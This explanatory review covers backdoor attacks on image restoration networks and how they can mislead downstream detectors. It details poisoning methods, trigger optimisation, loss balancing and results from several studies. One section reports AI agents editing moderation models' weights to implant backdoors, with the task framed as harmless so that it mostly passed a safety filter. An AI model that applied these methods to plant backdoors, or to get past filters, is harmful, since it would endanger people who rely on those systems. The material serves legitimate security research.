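# Backdoor attacks on image restoration networks and their effects on safety-critical perception

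## What is a backdoor in an image restoration network?

An image restoration network is a neural network that takes a degraded picture (noisy, blurred, low-resolution or streaked with rain) and estimates the clean one. Sometimes a person views the result, but in many systems it goes to another model, called the downstream model, such as a classifier or an object detector. A backdoor in a restoration network is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The network restores all other pictures normally.

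Suppose a car's camera takes grainy pictures at night, and a denoising network removes the grain before passing them to a pedestrian detector. The engineers have tested the denoiser on thousands of pictures, and it did well on every one. But when a picture contains one particular faint pattern, the denoiser outputs a street scene that looks fine and yet makes the detector give a wrong answer. Inspecting the detector would reveal nothing, because it is unaltered and the fault is in the denoiser.

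The car is hypothetical, but Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) built the same arrangement in *I2I Backdoor*. They placed a backdoored denoiser in front of unmodified classifiers and object detectors, and the denoised versions of triggered images caused those models to make errors. They tried to make the detectors report objects that weren't there, but did not try to make them miss a real object, such as a pedestrian.

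### Learning from pairs

Restoration networks typically learn from pairs. Each pair holds a degraded picture $x$ and the ground-truth image $y$, the clean picture that the network should reproduce. The network $F$ produces its attempt $F(x)$, a loss function measures how far the attempt lies from $y$, and the training procedure adjusts the weights a little to make that distance smaller. The loss that Gao, Ma and Chen (2026), in *Learning to Restore More*, use has two parts:

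$$L = \sqrt{\lVert F(x)-y\rVert_2^2+\epsilon^2}\;+\;0.1\,\lVert \mathrm{FT}(F(x))-\mathrm{FT}(y)\rVert_1$$

The first part is the pixel error, with a small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps the curve smooth near zero. The second uses the Fourier transform FT to compare the frequency content of the two pictures, which also penalizes missing fine texture. Gao and colleagues repeat the adjustment 400,000 times, each time using 32 crops of 256 by 256 pixels.

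The main restoration tasks are denoising, which removes grain; super-resolution, which raises the pixel count; deblurring, which reverses the smear of a moving camera or subject; and deraining and dehazing, which remove rain streaks and haze. Developers often create the degraded image in each training pair because the same scene can't be photographed with and without rain at the same instant. For denoising, Gao and colleagues took 8,594 photographs from four collections and added random noise at one of three strengths. For super-resolution, *Image Restoration Learning via Noisy Supervision in the Fourier Domain* (2025) describes the usual method of shrinking high-resolution photographs and having the network recover the originals; its training set was 800 photographs cut into 22,988 patches. Deraining and deblurring datasets come already paired, and Gao and colleagues used 13,712 pairs for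 deraining and 2,103 for deblurring.

Some methods do not use matched pairs. *UDA-Restoration* (2026) tests methods with and without them on driving scenes, where images are denoised before a model labels each pixel by what it shows. Its paired experiments add artificial rain, fog, glare, motion blur and sensor faults to recorded street pictures.

A network trained on input-target pairs learns what a correct picture is only from the targets. An attacker who sets the targets for some class of inputs therefore decides what the network will output for that class.

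### From stop signs to pictures

Early research on backdoors in neural networks focused on classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a standard detector for American traffic signs, trained on a dataset of 8,612 images. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training set, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note pasted on digitally, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. This is data poisoning, which means changing part of the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as $\rho = |I_p|/N$, where $I_p$ is the set of poisoned examples and $N$ is the size of the training set. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues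 found that a rate of 10% was enough to implant the backdoor.

The researchers tested three backdoored networks, each triggered by a different sticker. The networks misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with a yellow square, 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a flower. Their average accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked only the average would have accepted all three. Checking each class separately might have made a buyer suspicious, because the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. Nearly all of these tests used digitally altered images. The only physical test used a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a Post-it on it, which a backdoored network classified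 as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and changes only the input, usually with a small disturbance that exploits how the model happens to respond. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". One practical way to tell the two apart is to run the same pattern through a second network that a trusted party has trained for the same task. If the second network restores the image normally, the fault is in the first network's weights. This check is less reliable when the trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that changes a model's output when added to almost any picture. Jiang and colleagues use one as their trigger, and a clean network might also react to it somewhat.

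Replacing the label with a picture makes the attacker's job harder. The traffic-sign network had three kinds of sign to choose from, and the backdoor only had to steer it towards an answer it could already give. A restoration network outputs a colour for every pixel, and everything in its training pushes it to keep the scene it was given. In the notation of *I2I Backdoor*, the attacker needs one set of weights that satisfies two demands,

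$$F(X_n)=Y_n \quad\text{and}\quad F(X_b)=Y_b,$$

where $X_n$ is a clean image and $Y_n$ its proper restoration, while $X_b$ is a triggered image and $Y_b$ the backdoor target, the output that the attacker wants for it. ("Clean" here means free of the trigger; a clean image can be as noisy as you like.) Jiang and colleagues report that triggers from the classifier literature did not strike a good balance between the two demands, which is why they designed their own.

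The attacker also has more backdoor targets to choose from. The target can be a picture unrelated to the input, such as the image of a bug that Jiang and colleagues used, a poor restoration with the noise left in or increased, or the correct picture plus a faint disturbance that misleads the downstream model. Anyone looking at the screen would notice a bug in place of a street. The faint disturbance is more worrying in a safety-critical system because a person could inspect the restored picture and see nothing wrong.

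### Who could plant one

How an attacker plants a backdoor depends on what they control. The least demanding option is to control some of the training data, alter a number of pairs, and wait for somebody else to train on them. Some training photographs come from public sources. Of the 8,594 photographs in the denoising set above, 4,744 come from a collection that Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on All-in-One Image Restoration*, list as "Images collected from Internet". Uploading a doctored photograph is probably not enough, because the developer makes the noisy half of each pair from the clean half. A pattern in the photograph would end up in both halves, and the network would learn to preserve it instead of reacting to it. To tie a trigger directly to a false output, the attacker has to alter the pairs themselves. Deraining sets are more exposed because they circulate as finished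 pairs. Someone who re-hosts a popular set, or who works where it is put together, could change the two halves of a few hundred pairs independently.

An attacker who controls the whole training run has far more freedom, because they can choose the loss function as well as the data and keep adjusting until the clean results look right. Gu and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A company may pay an outside provider to train its model and accept the weights if accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed level, or it may download a ready-made model and adapt it. They tested the second case by retraining the last layers of a backdoored American traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs, and found that the backdoor survived in weakened form. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, while a network adapted from a clean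 original classified 70.2% of triggered ones correctly.

Jiang and colleagues assume the same kind of attacker for restoration, a provider who trains a backdoored network and offers it for download. The attack doesn't require the victim to do anything unusual. Gao and colleagues, for example, freeze the weights of pretrained restoration networks and attach small modules that handle new kinds of degradation. They were not studying attacks, but a backdoor in the frozen weights would presumably carry over to the extended network.

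An attacker who controls only the finished weights can add a backdoor without training, by changing some of the weights in a clean model and putting the altered copy where users will find it. Existing editing methods needed an optimisation procedure and some expertise. In the preprint *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (November 2026) had AI agents edit the weights. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 and targeted five vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. Three of these models screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in documents.

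The instructions prohibited gradient descent and training loops. Each agent inspected the target's weights, designed a trigger that changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, edited some weights, and submitted the result to a server that scored it on images the agent could not see. It repeated this until the backdoor worked or the budget ran out. In the text-generating moderation models, the edits formed a small circuit: filters in the image-processing part responded to the trigger, neurons that had been nearly inactive on ordinary pictures carried the signal forward, and further edits near the start or end of the language part made the model output the attacker's answer.

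On triggered images, the moderation models gave the attacker's answer 93% to 100% of the time, depending on model and dataset, and the document readers did so 78% to 100% of the time. The 78% came from a set of shop receipts, where long, narrow images distorted the forced answer. Performance on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights, and each run cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filter stopped one run out of eight, but the researchers presented the task to the agents as a harmless weight edit, so this is weak evidence of how the filter would treat a request that openly described the attack.

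None of the five models is a restoration network, so the result doesn't automatically apply to restoration. Forcing a short fixed answer such as "Safe" only requires changing a few output scores, whereas producing a false picture requires control over every pixel. One run comes close to the restoration case. On a moderation model called ShieldGemma 2, the Mythos agent edited the vision encoder, the part that turns pixels into features, so that any triggered image produced the features of a blank grey picture. The unedited language part then classified the image as safe, which is the correct output for a grey picture. A backdoored denoiser causes a pedestrian detector to fail in the same way, by falsifying the scene before the detector processes it.

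Dabholkar and colleagues write that an attacker could distribute the altered file through a public model hub such as Hugging Face, perhaps under a name one typo away from a popular model's (typosquatting). They add that an insider or intruder could tamper with the model in a running system. They also had an agent audit models' weights without running the models, and it flagged every backdoored model and none of the untouched ones. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the agents that edited the weights were trying to pass tests on images and had not been told to evade a weight inspection.

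### How the studies keep score

The usual measure of restoration quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the squared difference between two pictures averaged over all pixels, and MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, which is 255 in an 8-bit picture. If pixel values are rescaled from 0 to 1, the formula becomes $-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$. A higher value means the two pictures are closer, and each increase of 10 dB corresponds to a tenfold drop in squared error. A picture with noise that has a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels scores about 20 dB. The best networks in Gao and colleagues' comparison raise this to about 31.5 dB, which leaves a typical error of 7 levels per pixel. The same networks reach 39 dB on a standard deraining test, so a score is hard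 to interpret without knowing the task.

Backdoor studies use PSNR for two separate comparisons. Comparing the restored image with the ground truth measures restoration quality, while comparing the triggered input with the clean input measures how visible the trigger is. Most triggers in *TrojanMaxxing* score around 36 dB on the second comparison, which is the PSNR when every pixel changes by 4 levels (an MSE of 16). Dabholkar and colleagues infer from these scores that people cannot see the triggers, but they report no test with viewers.

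SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how closely two pictures match in brightness, contrast and local pattern, comparing them one small window at a time. Identical pictures score 1. The networks that Gao and colleagues tested score about 0.89 on denoising and 0.98 on deraining.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures using a trained image classifier. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, LPIPS feeds both pictures through the classifier and records the activations at several layers, usually five. It then scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two sets of activations, averages it over the picture, and adds up the layers. A lower score means the pictures are more alike. Evidence for this approach comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which collected human judgements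 of which pictures look alike and found that features of this kind matched them far better than PSNR or SSIM did.

Unlike these three scores, which describe images, the attack success rate measures how often the backdoor works, and its definition varies. Abbasi and colleagues define it for classifiers as the probability that a triggered input receives the attacker's label, and for detectors as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the intended error occurs. Dabholkar and colleagues exclude images that get the attacker's answer even without the trigger. If the attacker wants images rated safe, but a moderation model already rates 40 of 100 that way and the trigger has no effect, Abbasi's classifier definition gives 40% and Dabholkar's gives zero.

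Researchers studying a restoration network must also choose how to define a successful attack, because the output image almost never matches the backdoor target pixel for pixel. They can set a threshold for how close the output has to come, or count only how often the downstream model makes an error. A backdoored denoiser could score well on the first measure and badly on the second if it reproduced most of the target image but smoothed away the faint disturbance meant to fool the detector.

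## How is a network trained to restore normally and fail on a trigger?

An attacker who runs the training can turn the two demands on a backdoored network into two losses and lower both at once. Jiang and colleagues first circulated a method for this in July 2024, under the title *Backdoor Attacks against Image-to-Image Networks*. One loss covers clean images and the other covers triggered ones:

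$$F(X_n)=Y_n:\quad \mathcal{L}_m=\lVert F(X_n)-Y_n\rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad F(X_b)=Y_b:\quad \mathcal{L}_b=\lVert F(X_b)-Y_b\rVert_2^2$$

The main loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the squared error between the restored image and the ground truth. The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the squared error between the output for a triggered image and the backdoor target. In the restoration experiments, the target $Y_b$ is the same picture of a bug for every triggered image.

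### Why a picture is harder to force than a label

An attacker targeting a classifier only needs the chosen label to score highest, so the scores don't need to be precise. With a restoration network, the attacker needs every output value to be roughly right, and a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 of them.

Taneja, Chen and colleagues had already found, in *When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?* (2022), that simple trigger-based attacks of the kind that work on classifiers do poorly on image reconstruction networks. The attack improved significantly when they generated it by bi-level optimization, which nests one optimization problem inside another. In poisoning, the outer problem is usually to choose the poison and the inner one is to train the network on it. Because reconstruction networks also output images, Jiang and colleagues' claim to the first backdoor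 attack on image-to-image networks holds only if that term is read narrowly.

The two losses also conflict. In Jiang and colleagues' main setup, a triggered image differs from its clean version by at most 15 brightness levels out of 255 at any pixel, yet the same weights must turn the two into completely different images. A small change to the weights that moves the triggered output towards the bug tends to move the clean output that way too, and a change that repairs the clean output tends to bring the street back into the triggered one.

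The goals of restoring normally and failing on a trigger can conflict, and this appears in the gradients of their losses. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Jiang and colleagues count two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that a small step against one gradient raises the other loss. They report that such conflicts are common during backdoor training.

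### Balancing the two losses

Jiang and colleagues report that adding the main loss and the backdoor loss without weighting them works badly, because the larger one tends to dominate the sum. The simplest remedy is to fix the weights in advance, and they used 0.9 for the main loss and 0.1 for the backdoor loss. When they raised the backdoor weight step by step to 0.9 on one network, clean restoration fell sharply and the attack hardly improved. So the network learns the backdoor easily even with a tenth of the weight, and the attacker's main difficulty is keeping clean restoration intact.

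They also tried three methods that adjust the balance during training. Uncertainty weighting uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac12\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_m}{u_m}+\frac{\mathcal{L}_b}{u_b}+\log(u_m u_b)\right),$$

where the variances $u_m$ and $u_b$ stand for how uncertain each task is. For a fixed $\mathcal{L}_m$, the expression is smallest at $u_m=\mathcal{L}_m$, and the same goes for the backdoor loss. Each loss therefore ends up with a weight of about one over twice its own size, which stops the larger one from dominating. Dynamic weight averaging compares each loss with its value one step earlier and gives more weight to the one that is falling more slowly.

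Gradient projection (PCGrad) leaves the weights alone and edits the gradients. When the backdoor gradient $g_b$ conflicts with the main gradient $g_m$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_b \leftarrow g_b-\frac{g_b\cdot g_m}{\lVert g_m\rVert^2}\,g_m$$

In a network with only two weights, the gradients of the main and backdoor losses might be $g_m=(1,0)$ and $g_b=(-2,3)$. Their plain sum is $(-1,3)$, so a training step moves the weights along $(1,-3)$, which raises the main loss. Projection changes $g_b$ to $(0,3)$, the sum becomes $(1,3)$, and a small step along $(-1,-3)$ lowers both losses. This protects clean restoration, but the backdoor loss falls more slowly than it would with the plain sum.

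With the best trigger, these methods made little difference to the final denoising results. Jiang and colleagues score each network by adding two SSIM values, one between clean restorations and the ground truth and one between triggered outputs and the target, for a maximum of 2. Gradient projection scored 0.016 higher than fixed weights on one of the five networks, less than 0.004 higher on three others, and 0.005 lower on the fifth. Dynamic weight averaging did worse than fixed weights on four of the five. The stronger argument for the adaptive methods is speed, because the training loss fell faster with all three than with fixed weights.

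Training these backdoors takes little computing. With gradient projection, one pass over the training data took between 17 and 85 seconds on a single graphics card. The published loss curves cover 30 to 50 passes, so if training stopped there, each backdoor took about an hour or less to train.

### Fitting the trigger to the network

Jiang and colleagues do not pick their trigger by hand. They start from a random pattern $t$, add it to a degraded image, and measure how far the network's output is from the bug:

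$$\mathcal{L}_t=\lVert F(X_i+t)-Y_b\rVert_2^2$$

They then adjust the pattern to lower this loss, keeping the network's weights fixed. Each adjustment changes a pixel by 5 levels, with the total change limited to 15 levels in either direction, and they make about 20 adjustments on each of ten images. The result is a universal adversarial perturbation, which took between 18 seconds and about two minutes to compute, depending on the network.

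Such a pattern should disturb normal restoration less than a visible patch does, for two reasons. First, the procedure has already searched for a pattern that the network reacts to in the desired direction before backdoor training begins. Training then only has to strengthen that reaction, which takes smaller changes to the weights, whereas the network has to learn a reaction to a square in the corner from nothing. Second, the perturbation covers the whole picture, so every region contains part of the trigger. The signal from a corner square has to travel to every part of the picture, although restoring a stretch of road normally depends mostly on nearby pixels.

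The head start argument is Jiang and colleagues' own, borrowed from research on classifiers, while the point about distance is an inference from how restoration works. Neither has been tested directly. An obvious test would be to measure how far the perturbation alone moves the output of a clean network, but Jiang and colleagues do not report this. Yu et al. (2025) provide some independent support for the general idea in *Backdoor Attacks Against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger*. They also used universal perturbations as triggers to make their attack more effective, but they attacked models that score image quality.

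The main experiment covered denoising and super-resolution with five architectures called DPIR, SCUNet, MPRNet, MIRNet and ESRGAN. Besides the perturbation, Jiang and colleagues tested six triggers from the classifier literature:

- a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner
- a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels
- a shift in colour
- an Instagram filter
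- the bug picture blended in at a ratio of 0.1
- the bug picture added as a faint reflection, also at 0.1

The table gives results for MPRNet, a multi-stage restoration network, trained with gradient projection. "Clean" is the SSIM between restored clean images and the ground truth, and "target" is the SSIM between triggered outputs and the bug.

| Trigger | Denoising, clean | Denoising, target | Super-resolution, clean | Super-resolution, target |
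|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 0.9081 | – | 0.8737 | – |
| Universal perturbation | 0.9151 | 0.9995 | 0.8719 | 0.9879 |
| Blend | 0.8853 | 0.9944 | 0.6517 | 0.6036 |
| Reflection | 0.8831 | 0.9957 | 0.8418 | 0.7459 |
| Patch | 0.7452 | 0.9884 | 0.8715 | 0.4988 |
| Colour shift | 0.7430 | 0.8587 | 0.8341 | 0.3902 |
| Filter | 0.7390 | 0.9305 | 0.7659 | 0.2305 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7240 | 0.9963 | 0.8085 | 0.9779 |

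In denoising, the clean network reaches an SSIM of 0.9081. The network with the perturbation backdoor reaches 0.9151 on the same clean images, so someone comparing the two on those images would prefer the backdoored one. On triggered images, it outputs the bug almost perfectly (0.9995). The patch backdoor also produces the bug well (0.9884), but its SSIM on clean images falls to 0.7452, and a buyer who ran any test would notice the problem.

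In super-resolution, by contrast, clean restoration is as good with the patch as with the perturbation, but the patch's triggered outputs barely resemble the bug. On MIRNet, another of the five networks, the patch worked well in super-resolution for both clean restoration and triggered outputs. A patch therefore doesn't always damage restoration, and how it fails varies with the network and task. The perturbation is the only trigger that did reasonably well on all the networks and tasks.

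Jiang and colleagues write that the perturbation always achieves the highest total score. This is true with the best balancing method for each network and task, but another trigger scores higher in six of the 40 combinations of network, task and balancing method, sometimes only slightly.

In the denoising columns, the three triggers that harm clean denoising least are the perturbation, the blend and the reflection, which are also the three whose design uses the bug picture. Jiang and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. The blend and the reflection contain a faint copy of the picture, and the perturbation is found by searching for whatever makes the network output it. With gradient projection, the same three rank best for four of the five architectures. Perhaps amplifying a hint of the target is easier for a network than associating an unrelated trigger with it. In super-resolution the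 blend and the reflection lose this advantage, so the explanation is at best partial.

The patch has the lowest LPIPS score of the triggers on the denoising test images (0.0071, against 0.0317 for the perturbation), which would make it the least noticeable, yet a square in the corner is easy to see. Jiang and colleagues suspect that LPIPS is less sensitive to small local changes.

### Small test sets and one target

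The test sets were CSet8 for denoising and Set14 for super-resolution, which hold 8 and 14 pictures, judging by their names. MPRNet's apparent improvement from 0.9081 to 0.9151 is no reason to believe that a backdoor makes a denoiser better, because with eight pictures it could come from a single picture scoring 0.056 higher. Jiang and colleagues give one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs, so differences in the third decimal place mean little.

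The averages also don't show what kind of damage a bad trigger does. Using the patch as the trigger lowers MPRNet's clean denoising score by 0.163. Every picture may have become somewhat worse, or the network may have output the bug for about two of the eight pictures even though no patch was present. These would be very different faults in a car's camera.

A second experiment shows more clearly how the backdoor affects restoration quality. Jiang and colleagues retrained all five networks on both tasks with LPIPS as the loss, and in all ten cases the backdoored network's output was 2% to 6% further from the ground truth than the clean one's. The cases are not independent because they share the same few pictures, but the difference is probably real because it was in the same direction every time. It is also too small for a buyer to notice without a clean copy of the same network for comparison.

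The choice of target limits what the result shows more than the size of the test sets does. A network can store one fixed picture in its weights and reproduce it on demand, and Jiang and colleagues even propose using the backdoor this way to pass secret messages. They hid a picture of a text in the DPIR network and recovered it with an SSIM of 0.9887. A score near 1 therefore shows only that the network can recognise the trigger and recall a memorised picture. Altering one detail of a scene while leaving the rest alone is a different and probably harder task. Jiang and colleagues did use targets that depend on the input when they attacked classifiers and detectors through a denoiser.

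Jiang and colleagues added the trigger digitally in all of these tests. The perturbation has a specific value at every pixel, so an attacker could not print it on a sticker and attach it to a road sign. The attacker would need access to the image data between the sensor and the restoration network, or a way to make the pattern survive the lens, the sensor and a changing viewpoint, which these tests did not cover. Of the seven triggers, the patch would be the easiest to use physically, but it fails to keep the backdoor hidden in denoising.

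### A blurred face as the target

A few months earlier, *AS-FIBA* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had used a less conspicuous target to attack networks that restore photographs of faces. It rejected fixed target pictures because a conspicuous output exposes the attack. Its target is a blurred copy of the input, made by shrinking the input to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again, so a user will probably blame the photograph for the blur.

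The training resembles Jiang and colleagues' version with fixed weights, but it has a third term:

$$0.75\,\lVert F(I)-I_{gt}\rVert+0.125\,\lVert F(I_p)-I_{0.1}\rVert+0.125\,\lVert F(I'_p)-I_{gt}\rVert$$

Here $I$ is a degraded face, $I_{gt}$ the ground truth, $I_p$ the face with the trigger and $I_{0.1}$ the blurred copy. The last term trains the network to properly restore faces $I'_p$ that carry a different hidden pattern. Without this term, the network might blur any face with a faint disturbance, which would activate the backdoor by accident.

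Song and colleagues tested six face restoration networks on three sets of real photographs with four kinds of invisible trigger. They counted an attack as successful when the output was closer, as measured by LPIPS, to the blurred copy than to a clean network's restoration. Averaged over triggers and photographs, the attack succeeded between 78% and 96% of the time on five of the networks, but only 7.3% of the time on the sixth, GPEN. They do not explain why the attack usually failed on GPEN. GPEN relies on a pretrained generator of realistic faces, which might make blurry output hard to produce, but GFP-GAN does too, and the attack succeeded on it 91% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' belief that other architectures are also susceptible therefore needs to be tested on each architecture separately.

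Song and colleagues' trigger, which a neural network fits to each face, did no better on average than ISSBA, an older invisible trigger that also varies from image to image (81.7% against 81.8%). Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that triggers from classifier research do badly on restoration. The different targets may explain this. A blurred face is close to the input and not very far from a normal output, so the two losses should conflict less than when the network has to replace a street with a bug. This is a guess, because the triggers and networks also differed and neither group varied the target alone.

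Song and colleagues warn against triggers that look like heavy degradation, because training on them adapts the network to unrealistic damage and harms its handling of ordinary images. Jiang and colleagues' denoising tests with gradient projection are consistent with this warning. The Gaussian noise trigger worsened performance on clean images in three of the five networks. ESRGAN's score fell the most, from 0.9112 to 0.5912, while DPIR and SCUNet each lost less than 0.03.

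### Other restoration tasks

Later work has mostly focused on super-resolution and generative models. *BadSR* (2025) attacks super-resolution networks by poisoning their training data, without controlling the training itself. *BadRefSR* (2025) attacks super-resolution networks that use a second, sharper image as a guide, and puts the trigger in that image.

*MixBridge* (2025) attacks bridge models, generative networks that turn a degraded picture into a clean one in many small steps. A mixture of these models, trained on photographs of faces, learned inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture) together with three separate backdoors, which worked nearly 100% of the time. The mixture also produced better backdoor images than a single model, as one would expect if the tasks compete for the same weights.

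A trigger can lie outside the picture. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) uses the condition of a radio link to trigger a backdoor in a network that reconstructs pictures from the radio signal. In one demonstration, the network reconstructs pictures normally when the signal is about 30 times stronger than the noise, and outputs the attacker's picture when the noise is about 30 times stronger than the signal. In another, the trigger is a change from a steady link to one that fades. A denoiser with a similar backdoor might fail only above a certain level of grain, so nightfall could trigger it without any action by the attacker. This is speculation, since the experiments concern radio links.

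A limited search found no published backdoor study on deraining, dehazing, low-light enhancement or all-in-one restoration (a single network for several kinds of degradation), and no independent replication of Jiang and colleagues' results. The nearest work on bad weather concerns adversarial examples. *Enhancing robustness of weather removal* (2024) proposes a defence against such attacks on deraining and dehazing networks. *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient* (2023) includes an attack designed to leave the haze in the output. This goal would also suit a backdoor, because haze left on a road after dehazing looks like the result of bad weather.

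## How are poisoned training images kept from being noticed?

In Jiang and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains the network, so nobody else sees the training pairs. If an attacker instead uploads a dataset for others to use, developers can inspect the pairs. With the bug as the backdoor target, they would find many street images with the same bug as their ground truth. *BadSR*, the attack on super-resolution mentioned above, measured how much such a swapped ground truth differs from the picture it replaces. The PSNR was 5.25 dB, which means a typical error of about 139 brightness levels per pixel, and the SSIM was 0.10.

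Researchers who attack classifiers faced this problem earlier. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish dirty-label attacks, which give an image containing the trigger a wrong label, from clean-label attacks, which keep the correct label and use a trigger designed to interfere with the features the network learns. The stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs were an example of dirty-label poisoning. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a clean-label attack, notes that mismatched labels are easier for people and data filters to catch.

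The clean-label approach doesn't apply directly to restoration networks, because they have no class labels and the attacker has to change the ground-truth image to teach a false output. But the change can be surprisingly small.

### A ground truth that is almost right

*BadSR* assumes an attacker who posts a poisoned super-resolution dataset on a public website and knows nothing about the network that a developer will train on it. The attacker does have a surrogate model to stand in for that network. The experiments used RRDBNet, the network used in ESRGAN, as the surrogate.

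The attacker first alters the high-resolution ground truth $y$. The aim is a picture $y_p$ that a person would take for the original, but that produces nearly the same internal activations in the surrogate as the backdoor target $y_t$ does:

$$\min_{y_p}\lVert f(y_p)-f(y_t)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert y_p-y\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate's features and $\epsilon$ limits how much the image can change. The procedure makes 50 small adjustments to each image, which takes about 18 seconds. Compared with the originals, the altered ground truths have a PSNR of 28.97 dB, meaning a typical pixel is off by about 9 levels, and an SSIM of 0.69.

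The paper describes the poisoned images as almost identical to the originals, which seems overstated. EDSR, one of the networks in the same experiments, enlarges photographs fourfold and still reaches an SSIM of 0.83 with the originals on the DIV2K test images. The paper reports no test with viewers, who would probably see an error of 9 levels as grain in a smooth sky.

It may seem odd that a network can learn anything distinct from a ground truth that has hardly changed. Write the poisoned ground truth as $y+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the small change. A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average of all the ground truths that could belong to its input. For a triggered image $x'$ this is

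$$F(x')=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x']+\mathbb{E}[\eta\mid x'].$$

The first term is the normal restoration and the second is what the poison adds. If the attacker had used random noise that raised a given pixel by 9 levels in half the pairs and lowered it by 9 in the other half, the changes would average to zero and the network would learn nothing from them. But all the changes in *BadSR* push towards the features of one target, so they should have a common part that does not average out. The trigger then determines when the network adds that part. This explanation follows from the loss function, but *BadSR* does not test it separately.

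The attack is limited for the same reason. The network is never trained to produce an output that differs much from a normal restoration. The researchers acknowledge that their networks generate pictures with only some features of the target image, but they find that this is enough to disturb a downstream model.

The trigger is a faint disturbance that the attacker adds to the low-resolution image and adjusts over 300 steps to make the surrogate's restoration as bad as possible. Two penalties keep the disturbance small, one on its overall size and one on the LPIPS distance between the altered and unaltered images. The attacker computes a separate trigger for each image, which takes about 71 seconds on an Nvidia A800 graphics card and is too slow for live video.

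Finally, the attacker chooses which pairs to poison, preferring those that affect the network's weights most. A genetic algorithm starts from many candidate subsets, scores each by the total size of its gradients minus a penalty for the number of images, and recombines the best ones. On the LIIF network, this selection helped most when the attacker poisoned few pairs. It raised the attack success rate from 50.4% to 68.4% with 5% of the training set poisoned, from 80.1% to 85.7% with 10%, and from 90.2% to 91.9% with 30%.

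In the main experiments, the researchers attacked five networks, using a poisoning rate of 10% on DIV2K, a standard set of high-resolution photographs. They counted an attack as successful if a ResNet-50 classifier they had trained recognised the target in the output. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 81% to 90% of triggered images, depending on the network and test set. These rates are approximate because the classifier was wrong on about 8% of its test images. On clean images, the PSNR of the backdoored networks was only 0.05 to 0.19 dB lower than that of clean networks.

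The networks must have learned from the poisoned data to associate the trigger with a spoiled restoration. When a white patch in the corner replaced the optimised trigger, with the same poisoned ground truths, the attack succeeded 80% to 90% of the time, and such a patch does not have this effect on a clean network. The paper gives no result for triggered images on a clean network, so the optimised trigger, which is designed to spoil restorations, might also spoil those of a clean network.

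Jiang and colleagues' universal perturbation did worse than the patch here, at 68% to 80%, and harmed clean restoration more, although it was the most reliable trigger in their own experiments. *BadSR* does not explain the reversal. Perhaps the perturbation works best only when the attacker can fit it to the network under attack and balance the losses during training.

Allowing larger changes to the ground truth helps the attacker only a little. Raising the limit fourfold increased the attack's success rate on LIIF from 85.7% to 88.9%, but reduced the PSNR of the poisoned ground truths to below 20 dB.

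### A trigger in the reference image

*BadRefSR* leaves the low-resolution image unchanged and puts the trigger in the reference, a sharp second image from which some super-resolution networks copy fine texture. As in *BadSR*, the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and has no control over training. However, the attacker does not disguise the ground truth, and replaces it in every poisoned example with the same picture, which contains letters, buildings and plants.

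The reference image gives an attacker a separate route into the system, and people pay less attention to it. Dai and Jiang (2026) point out in *RefSR-Adv* that an operator may verify the low-resolution image with a hash or a digital signature, but this check would still pass if an attacker altered only the reference. Users also rarely see the reference. *BadRefSR* adds that the reference and the input normally differ in brightness, so a mild colour filter wouldn't look out of place.

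Who supplies the reference depends on the system. In research datasets, people have paired images with references by hand. *RASR* (2025) proposes retrieving references automatically from an image database instead. An attacker could then try to plant a triggered picture in the database, but would also have to get the system to retrieve it for the right input. On a device with several cameras, another camera can provide the reference. *Reference-based Video Super-Resolution Using Multi-Camera Video Triplets* (2022) sharpens ultra-wide video with frames from cameras of longer focal length, and *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) suggests the same approach for glasses with multiple cameras. An attacker would then have to tamper with the second camera's feed or place the trigger in the scene.

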